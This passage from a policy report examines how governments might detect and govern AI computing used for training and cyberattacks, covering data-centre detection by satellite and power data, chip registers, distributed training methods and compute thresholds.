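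Model developers can require identification only from people who want their strongest models or help with building exploits. A cloud company that rents out a server can't easily be this selective, because it doesn't know what its customers will ask the model to do.

### Do checks just push attackers to open models?

Any check would fall mostly on lawful users, who greatly outnumber attackers. Security professionals would probably be affected most, because testing a client's defences involves much the same work as breaking in. The attack frameworks that worry the NCSC were originally made for such testers. It seems reasonable to require a one-time identity check before giving these professionals access to a model that can build exploits. Checking every customer who rents a server is harder to justify, because it would inconvenience far more people and an attacker with suitable hardware wouldn't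 need to rent.

The other objection is that attackers who can't get a closed model will use an open one. There is already some evidence that they have alternatives. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open models give attackers more options outside monitored services, and that underground markets sell customised models and AI hacking services.

An attacker who has to switch from a closed model to an open one gets a weaker tool, because open models are some months behind the best closed ones in hacking. Some attackers buy illegally resold access to closed models even though they could download an open model for free. This suggests that closed models offer them something extra, though low prices or convenience may also explain the purchases.

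Defenders also lose information when attackers switch to open models. Anthropic could warn organisations in 2025 because the attack ran on Anthropic's service. If the group had run an open model on its own servers, no developer would have had the requests to examine. A ban can therefore make an attacker both less capable and harder to observe.

Checks and monitoring seem worth having for the strongest closed models, because attackers would lose the most by switching away from them. These measures do much less to protect badly defended organisations, because the older open models that Loui describes are already good enough to attack these organisations.

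## What can governments see of large AI computing sites?

Governments can fairly easily find the sites where companies train the largest AI models. A data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts shows up in satellite images, and its owner usually needs permits and a large grid connection. A site a tenth of that size looks much like a hotel or a supermarket from outside, and the four servers in the earlier example of attacks on a thousand companies would fit in an ordinary office building. Premise 3, that governments can see large amounts of computing power, therefore holds for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, is doubtful at 10²⁵ and fails for most attacks. Even at the largest sites, governments can't tell from outside the building what the chips are doing.

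### How large the sites are

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes a 100-megawatt data centre as large but no longer big enough for frontier training. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts and Anthropic's New Carlisle site about 751, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Epoch AI gives a much higher figure for New Carlisle, 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, possibly because large sites open in stages.

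The equipment inside is also getting denser. Data centres stack servers in cabinets called racks, and a rack of AI chips now draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts. A rack drawing more than 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, which older data centres can't provide without rebuilding. Two of the densest racks can draw 500 kilowatts, slightly more than the earlier estimate of the power needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

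### Following the chips

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that this concentration makes it feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. They don't think anyone could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. Governments could also cross-check chip counts against shipments of the scarcest component, which give a rough ceiling on how many AI chips anyone can produce. Epoch AI found that packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and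 that memory did so through 2025.

In principle, chip tracking could cover sites of any size, because a complete register would list even the eight chips in a single server. It might also expose secret state projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that classified programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

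No such register covers the world's chips today, so outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI estimates chip numbers from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Since October 2026, it has also used customs records to estimate how much AI compute each country has.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100, a million chips could carry out about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, or about 300 of 10²⁵.

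Chip makers and server sellers probably hold much of the missing information in confidential records, which governments could demand. But knowing a chip's first buyer doesn't establish where the chip is now, because owners resell chips, rent them out and sometimes smuggle them. A new register would also provide little information about chips that people had already bought.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so the records of those components' suppliers might reveal a site whose owner had hidden its chip purchases.

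### Finding the building

Epoch AI has mapped a large share of the world's AI data centres using mostly public information. According to its *Methodology*, the group starts from news reports, company announcements and existing databases, then searches satellite images for the building. Warehouses and factories can look similar from above, so it looks for a combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

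Building permits provide much of the detail. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a data centre in the United States normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and how much power each produces. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. But local governments differ in what they publish, and owners change their plans.

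Cooling equipment is the best outside clue to a site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates the power available to the computing equipment like this:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

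The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an implausible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious outside fans, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

Epoch AI's map covered about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put the figure at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But it warns that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute.

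### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest data centre that satellites can reveal at around 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. (At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier, the figure would be closer to 7,000.) A site of this size usually has large cooling towers, which are only economic above 5 to 10 megawatts. These stand out on a small building, because only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one.

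A one-megawatt data centre can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100-kilowatt one fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, like those on 43% of US commercial buildings.

There is little direct evidence for the limit. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit is based on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

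Searching a whole country for data centres is also harder than recognising one in a picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. It concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for following known construction projects than for finding unknown data centres, because the buildings may look too generic to identify. Owners may also try to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think sites near the top of that range would be hard to hide.

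Satellite images are very useful for checking what companies say. In April 2025 the developer of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

Satellites can also help show whether a finished site is running. At Meta's data centre in Eagle Mountain, Utah, Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* points to coloured smears left in the image by moving fans, and to cars parked at the entrances. Thermal cameras may give more direct evidence. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, says its images show which substations and cooling systems are under load. Its newest satellite can show details 3.5 metres across, which is fine enough to study parts of a large site but probably not to notice one warm server room in an office block.

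### Grid connections

A developer that wants a large amount of electricity has to apply to a utility for a connection, usually long before the site opens. These applications give a government its earliest warning of a new site, apart from land purchases and leaks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to first operation in the United States, and 42 months in Germany.

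The main problem is that many requests never become data centres. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) explains that developers may submit the same project to several utilities before choosing a location. US energy regulators have warned that this leads to double counting. In PJM, a regional electricity market covering 13 states and the District of Columbia, developers plan data centres with a combined demand of 48.5 gigawatts, about 30% of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. PJM now checks whether large requests are duplicates and how likely they are to go ahead.

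For a government that wants to find every large AI site, missing some is a more serious problem than counting too many. Inspectors can remove a cancelled project from the list, but grid connection requests won't reveal a developer who rents space in an existing data centre or takes over a factory that already has a suitable connection.

### Metered demand

Once a site is running, the utility can see how much electricity it uses and when. A data centre's demand stays high and fairly steady around the clock, while most businesses use less at night. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that authorities inspect sites with unusually high demand, and notes that countries share electricity data more readily than other intelligence.

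A utility can easily notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but the load could come from several kinds of site. Koopmanschap and Barten list aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. A 2023 estimate, which was probably too low, put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide at between 335 and 1,325. A government could check a list of this length, especially with satellite images to narrow it down.

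The list is much longer at 100 kilowatts, where it includes 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide, plus millions of American businesses with similar demand. Power data are therefore a weak clue at one megawatt and almost worthless at 100 kilowatts.

A small group of chips inside a big data centre is even harder to pick out. If a company trains a model with 3 megawatts of chips in a 100-megawatt building, the building's electricity use may not change noticeably, because other customers would otherwise have used the space. Governments also need the utility's cooperation to track electricity use, so they can do it at home but usually not in a rival country.

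Electricity use is becoming a weaker sign of large-scale AI computing as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If this continued for five years, a training run that now draws 45 megawatts would need only about 4, even without better algorithms.

### Power from outside the grid

A site with its own power plant may barely appear in a utility's records. An older analysis by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommended on-site generation as the quickest way to power very large AI sites, because new transmission lines and power stations could face ten-year delays. In March 2026 major technology companies signed a White House pledge to build, bring or buy the power they need, according to Sofi. On-site generation is therefore likely to become more common, so a data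 centre with its own turbines will look less suspicious.

Large private power plants also leave traces, though. In 2024 xAI sought to run its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, partly on gas turbines, and local rules allowed 15 temporary ones. The Federation of American Scientists reports that photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. Gas turbines also need air-quality permits in the United States. Epoch AI finds that data centres with their own power almost always connect to the grid eventually.

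On-site generation is a bigger problem at smaller sites and in countries that want to hide their sites. A one-megawatt site can run on one or two generators like those hospitals keep for emergencies. A state could secretly power a much larger site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

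Nobody can control electricity at its source the way a few governments might control AI chips. Almost every country generates power, whether from gas, coal, sunlight, wind, water or uranium. Many companies sell the equipment, and none dominates the market as ASML does for advanced chipmaking machines. A government that withheld power from an AI developer would only affect sites in its own territory, and the developer could often generate power itself.

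### What operators have to report

The European Union already requires data centres to report their energy use. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to sites whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, enough for about 390 H100s in eight-chip servers. Operators must report details including the site's owner, location, floor area, power demand and total energy use. The European Commission can see the data for every site and national governments can see those for sites in their own countries, but the public can see only totals.

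The regulation is meant to improve energy efficiency and doesn't require operators to say which AI models they train or run. The reports also come too late to reveal a training run in progress. They are due by 15 May and cover the previous calendar year, so the electricity for a run that ended in March 2026 wouldn't appear until spring 2027.

Many operators haven't reported at all. About 770 data centres, roughly 36% of those that should have, took part in the first round, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Others submitted incomplete reports. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-centre operators, found that 27% of the Dutch sites that reported, which account for 48% of the floor space, left out their energy use. A missing report is therefore currently no reason to suspect that a site is hiding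 something.

The Commission wants to add a public label that grades each site's energy and water efficiency from A to G. The July 2026 draft keeps the 500-kilowatt threshold and exempts data centres that support defence and civil protection, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). The exemption would leave out some of the sites most relevant to state hacking. The Commission put forward its proposal on 21 September, giving the European Parliament and member states two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The first labels are due in 2027. The Commission is also considering minimum performance standards and is consulting on them until 14 December, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

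Texas's Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, covers much larger sites, where new customers want at least 75 megawatts at one location. These customers must give details of their backup generators and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state, which should reduce double counting. Utilities must also be able to cut power during a grid emergency to large customers that connect after 2025. The law is meant to keep the grid reliable and doesn't require anyone to disclose what an AI model can do.

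### Which training runs and attacks are large enough to see

The table compares these limits with the earlier estimates of power needs. It assumes that each activity has a site to itself and that training takes 90 days on H100s.

| Activity | Power | Above the 10 MW satellite limit? | Large enough for EU reporting? | Large enough for the Texas rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 225 MW | Yes | Yes | Yes |
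| Training at 10²⁶ FLOP | 45 MW | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training at 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.5 MW | No | Yes | No |
| Training at 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.45 MW | No | Just too small | No |
| 100,000 attack runs a month | 3.9 MW | No | Yes | No |
| 1,000 attack runs a month | 39 kW | No | No | No |

A 10-megawatt site could complete a training run of about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, or twice that in 180. Both figures are well below Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview, so secretly reproducing that model with similar methods would require a larger site, which satellites could probably find.

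Training GLM-5.3, one of the best open hacking models, may have taken only 3 to 6 megawatts, so a company could have done it at a site too small for satellites to identify reliably. In practice, most companies train in larger data centres, where a government would see the building but not the particular training run.

Monitoring attacks through their electricity use is close to hopeless. A government would have to find a few kilowatts of demand among millions of businesses, and the servers could be in any country.

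### What power data can't show

A data centre can use the same chips to train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next. A government can't tell which it is doing from the electricity bill alone. Some companies know the answer for their own sites, but outsiders need separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers devote to research, training and running models. Epoch AI couldn't get these figures directly from its data on chip sales and ownership.

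Even finding out who is using the chips can be difficult. Epoch AI notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and others, and often keep the arrangements for a particular data centre secret. Watching the site's internet traffic wouldn't help much either because, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain, the chips in a training run exchange most of their data over the site's internal network.

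Even if a government learned that a site was training a model, it wouldn't know whether the model would be good at hacking, or whether customers would use it to test their own defences or break into someone else's network. To find out, it would need information from the developer or cloud company, inspectors inside the building, or a way to check the chips, which a later section discusses.

Power data are more useful for ruling things out. A site limited to one megawatt would need about 11 years to do the work of a 90-day, 45-megawatt training run on the same hardware. If a government could trust the meter and rule out other sources of power, it could be confident that nobody was using the site to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. It couldn't rule out a smaller training run, or someone running a stolen model on a few servers.

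### A shortage slows everyone

Electricity already limits how fast AI companies can grow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data centre about $550 million over its lifetime, compared with about $441 million if electricity prices doubled. Companies will therefore pay a lot to get power sooner. In 2026 New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, partly to keep households from paying for grid upgrades that might prove unnecessary.

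A shortage restricts models that design medicines along with those that find software flaws, and companies that test their models carefully along with those that don't, though people sometimes treat such limits as a form of AI safety policy. A shortage also does nothing about models that already exist. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the 100-million-token attack described earlier costs about $4, so even a large price increase wouldn't deter attackers.

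An electricity shortage could help developers who are behind. A company that needs 300 megawatts for its next frontier model may wait years for a grid connection, while one that needs 5 megawatts to match an older model can probably find space in an existing data centre. If the leaders slow down more than the followers, defenders have less time to use a better model before attackers get a similar one.

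Companies can also build in other countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that major sites in the United Arab Emirates take about 22 months to start operating, slightly less than in the United States. If a government delays a data centre at home, the same model may be trained in a country where that government has less authority.

### Using electricity as a lever

Some people who worry about AI risks want governments to use the power supply more deliberately to oversee and control large AI sites. These sites need grid connections and permits, and a government could attach conditions to both. An operator might have to disclose its main customers, say whether it trains frontier models and agree to independent checks. In an emergency, officials could order the utility to cut the site's power, and rules on backup generators could make that order more effective.

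Electricity companies already treat some kinds of computing differently. Québec's state-owned utility, Hydro-Québec, has a special tariff for businesses that use at least 50 kilowatts to mine cryptocurrency. With two hours' notice, it can make them cut demand to 5% of their recent peak, for up to 300 hours a year. Customers who misstate their use can face extra connection costs. Kazakhstan's state electricity company has cut off cryptocurrency miners altogether when the grid was under strain.

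The Québec threshold is low enough to cover five eight-chip servers, which makes it a more relevant precedent for hacking than the EU or Texas rules. But cryptocurrency mining is a single, recognisable activity that a customer can declare in advance, whereas an AI server may do harmless work for most of the day and be used to attack a network for three hours.

Supporters of controlling AI through its electricity supply describe this as one layer of defence among several. They expect it to fail where dangerous models are cheap to run, widely distributed, hidden or in another country, and they accept that companies may move abroad or generate their own power. Cutting power to a data centre could also interrupt hospitals, banks or emergency services that rely on it. Energy regulators know little about AI, and a government could abuse disclosure rules to watch its citizens or favour particular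 companies.

An emergency power cut would be most useful if a company refused to stop a dangerous model, or had lost control of it, and officials knew which site was running it. When US officials restricted Mythos in June 2026, Anthropic complied, so there was no need to cut the power. Requiring operators to disclose information before a site is connected to the grid would be useful more often. At sites of tens or hundreds of megawatts, this could give a government the names of customers and the purpose of the computing, which it can't get from a meter or a satellite. Operators would have a strong reason to answer because a delayed connection would be expensive.

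## Can training be spread over many small sites?

Governments can find the largest training runs because developers put tens of thousands of chips in one place, where the chips can exchange enormous amounts of data during training. Newer methods cut this traffic by a factor of 100 or more, and groups of volunteers have used them to train models over ordinary internet connections. The largest such run made public so far used about a thousandth of the compute that Greenblatt guessed was used to train Mythos Preview. A state could probably carry out a much larger run this way, so governments that want to track training would have to count chips as well as look for large data centers.

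### Why the chips sit together

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work through different parts of the training text. After each batch, every group calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then average their changes, so all the copies are identical when the next batch starts. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, this happens several times a second.

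The list of changes is about as large as the model, so the links between chips have to be very fast. Chips inside a server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same data centre exchange tens (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). A home internet connection is roughly a thousand times slower than the links between servers.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections using ordinary methods. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange of data between participants would take about eight days. The run needs some 235,000 exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years.

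### Exchanging updates less often

The obvious remedy is to exchange changes less often. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give an example in which a batch takes 4 seconds to compute and an exchange over the internet takes 60. The chips then spend this share of their time computing:

share = computing time ÷ (computing time + exchange time)

The share is 4 ÷ 64, or about 6%, with an exchange after every batch, and rises to 2,000 ÷ 2,060, or about 97%, with one exchange every 500 batches.

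Copies of a model drift apart when they train separately for a long time, and simply averaging them gives a worse model. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, addresses this with two optimisers, which are procedures for turning the calculated changes into new parameter values. One updates each copy locally, and the other combines the copies' accumulated changes at each exchange. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a model this way on eight separate groups of chips, and it performed as well as one trained in the ordinary way, with 500 times less communication.

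DiLoCo sends less data in total but sends it all at once, so the chips still need a fast link for short periods. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, and rounds the numbers it sends to four bits. Epoch AI estimates that this cuts the bandwidth needed by a factor of 100 compared with ordinary training.

The latest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), lets each group of chips carry on when another fails or falls behind. In a simulation of hardware failures among 2.4 million chips, dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised the share of useful work from 40% to 86%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a real test in which a 12-billion-parameter model was trained across four regions of the United States with 236 times less bandwidth than usual, and matched the quality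 of training in a single data centre.

Training still becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI cites later experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one site to produce an equally good model.

### The largest public runs

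The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024, on up to 112 H100s in 14 places. Anyone with suitable hardware could join two of the main runs of 2026: Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues describe in *Covenant-72B* (2026), and Pluralis-8B, by Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research.

| Run | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants | Efficiency |
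|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 | Chips computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 17 at a time, at least 70 in total | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 63% as efficient as H100s in one place |

The efficiency figures aren't comparable. The first two exclude any loss in model quality, and the third measures how much text the run processed for the computing power it had. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that such projects don't usually report their total computing and communication costs, so it is hard to say how much more they cost than ordinary training.

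Covenant-72B is an advance on INTELLECT-1. Its participants exchanged heavily compressed changes every 30 steps, which cut the traffic more than 4,000-fold, and each exchange took about 70 seconds. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text, but it dates from 2023. Completing a large distributed run doesn't guarantee a capable model. Consilience, which was also trained over the internet, has 40 billion parameters and scored 24.2% on the same test, about the score expected from guessing among four answers.

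Training in one place remains much easier. In August 2026 the Marin project, which publishes its work as it goes, began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports 18 trillion tokens of training data, which implies about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B used. The run uses 11 racks of Nvidia chips for about three months, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Eleven racks would draw less than 3 megawatts, even at the top of the range given earlier for AI racks. An organisation training on this scale therefore has no technical need to spread the work out, and its site would already be below the satellite limit.

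Covenant-72B's training compute is about one thousandth of Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview, and about one fifteenth of the estimate for GLM-5. The comparison with GLM-5 is more relevant to hacking, because Z.ai built one of the best open hacking models on a base model of roughly GLM-5's size.

### How far it could grow

Epoch AI thinks distributed training at the frontier is technically feasible. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic ways of saving bandwidth, and better compression could in theory support a run with 64 times as much compute over the same connections. Exchanging data between sites while the chips keep computing could allow another fourfold increase. These two improvements would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though nobody has tested all the methods together at that scale.

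Finding enough chips is harder. Epoch AI makes two comparisons to estimate how many a volunteer network might gather:

- Folding@home, a project in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A network that fast could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about the size of GPT-4's.
- The Bitcoin network represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

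On this basis, Epoch AI expects the largest networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The comparisons are loose. Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation is very different work from training a model, and Bitcoin miners earn money from their machines, which can't train models.

The compute used in distributed training runs grew about 20-fold a year from 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, distributed training would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that it will do so this decade. Recent growth also looks slower than the long-term trend, since the eightfold increase from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B took about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year. A distributed run would match GLM-5's estimated compute in late 2027 at that rate, or in early 2027 at 20-fold a year.

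### Large campuses, mid-sized sites and volunteers

People use the term "distributed training" for quite different arrangements, and governments face a different problem with each.

The biggest AI companies already train across several of their own data centres. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Companies do this mainly for power, because one gigawatt in each of several places may be easier to get than several gigawatts in one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would draw more than 800 megawatts on average, so governments could easily see all of them. These companies probably make the strongest hacking models, but spreading out their training does little to hide it.

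Governments can find volunteers more easily than they can control them. Volunteers recruit in public, and Covenant-72B's participants coordinated through a blockchain, a shared record that anyone can read. But there may be no company that a government can order to stop. Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem, though they note that no project had yet removed every central point of control. That still seems to be true. Pluralis admitted each participant to its run through a single gatekeeper, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their changes through the storage service of one American company, Cloudflare.

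For now, volunteers also have little reason to train a hacking model, since Z.ai gives away a much better one than they could make. Kryś and colleagues think volunteer training would matter more if companies stopped publishing their models.

For hacking, the most serious case is a state that divides a training run among mid-sized sites. A state can buy thousands of chips, pay staff to run them and keep the result secret. It would gain nothing by dividing a run the size of GLM-5's, which needs only about 3 megawatts. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which needs 45 megawatts at a single site, would stand out less if it were split among sites that each drew no more than a few megawatts.

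*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates an extreme version of this, in which every site is smaller than the strictest reporting limit anyone has proposed. The hardware for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $31 million, roughly three times as much as for a run in one place. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $3.8 billion, and the model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently in one place with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Costs rise much less steeply with larger sites, so a state with a few medium-sized data centres would probably do better.

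These figures are uncertain because Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters to models 10 to 300 times as large. Among these examples, the only published attempt to link a few mid-sized sites is less impressive. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained across three supercomputers. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place. The paper calls the value of such training today "operational rather than competitive". The method may improve, and a state could spend far more on it, but nobody has publicly shown that it works at the scale Rahman simulates.

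### Post-training and attacks divide more easily

Pre-training is the hardest stage to spread out because every batch of text changes the model. Post-training by reinforcement learning needs far fewer exchanges between sites because the developer updates the parameters only after scoring many attempts at a task. Kryś and colleagues say the computers may process text a thousand times for each update. Machines that only make attempts need less memory than machines that update the model. They can send back text and scores, which are tiny compared with a full set of changes to the parameters.

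Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way. More than 800 machines produced attempts, using about four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. The attempts could come from a version a few updates old, so the machines didn't have to wait for the latest one. But the finished model seems to have performed worse than the one it started from. Kryś and colleagues can't tell whether the distributed method or some other flaw was the cause.

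This matters for hacking because Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking through post-training alone. A group that started from a published model could skip pretraining, the stage that is hardest to distribute. It would still need good practice tasks and some well-connected chips to update the model. A model as large as GLM-5.3 also doesn't fit on the consumer graphics cards that many volunteers own.

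Running a finished model is the easiest work to spread out, because its copies don't need to exchange anything with each other. The four servers in the earlier example of a thousand attacks a month could be in four different countries and work just as well. *Beyond Training* notes that many small deployments, each too small to detect, might together use as much compute as a single frontier one. It suggests governing the chips themselves in such cases.

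### Counting chips instead of sites

Splitting a training run across many sites makes each site smaller, but the run usually needs more chips in total because distributed training is less efficient. Rahman therefore thinks a chip register would work especially well against this kind of training. Kryś and colleagues agree that computing power still matters and expect export controls to remain relevant.

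The main weakness is the stock of chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips may be unaccounted for. Even if distributed training needed six times as much compute as ordinary training, those chips could carry out five training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses Mueller's more sceptical view that AI computing is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require total control over the world's computing infrastructure. The paper warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs within a decade if distributed training continues to improve. This is a strong argument against relying on satellites and power meters, but a weaker one against counting AI chips, which are far less common than computers in general and come from a few suppliers.

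Governments could also require owners to report smaller clusters. Most proposed limits count only processing speed, so Rahman would add a memory limit equal to the memory of 16 H100s. The added limit would raise the cost of an unreported 10²⁵ training run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. It would not help with attacks, because a server with eight H200s can run GLM-5.2 and falls below both limits. Kryś and colleagues point out that cloud companies would need to share information to recognise a training run divided between their rented chips.

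More sites also mean more people who know about the run. The United States already pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of any resulting penalty, and Rahman suggests similar rewards for reporting illegal training. Intelligence agencies and auditors could look for large purchases of chips, while inspectors who found one site might find evidence there that leads to the others. Rahman rates the main options as follows:

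| Measure | Against companies and other groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for reporting | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends combining them, and rejects limits on internet speed and monitoring of internet traffic as impractical or ineffective. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, but the lower ratings against states are plausible because a state can buy chips through its own agencies, punish staff who leak information, and refuse entry to foreign inspectors unless a treaty requires it to admit them.

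## What do today's laws and export controls reach?

Laws that apply above a set amount of training compute would probably cover Mythos Preview, but most would not cover GLM-5.3. US limits on chip sales have left Chinese developers short of computing power, yet Z.ai still made a good hacking model. When US officials wanted to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, they sent the company a letter rather than using chip limits or compute thresholds, and within hours no customer could use the model. Premise 4, that governments can act on what they see, therefore holds best for closed models from companies in their own country.

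### What the compute thresholds require

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties. It is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can work out how much compute a model will use before training starts, but nobody can test the model's hacking ability until it exists.

The European Union has the lowest threshold of those discussed here. Under its AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can try to show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect its weights from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

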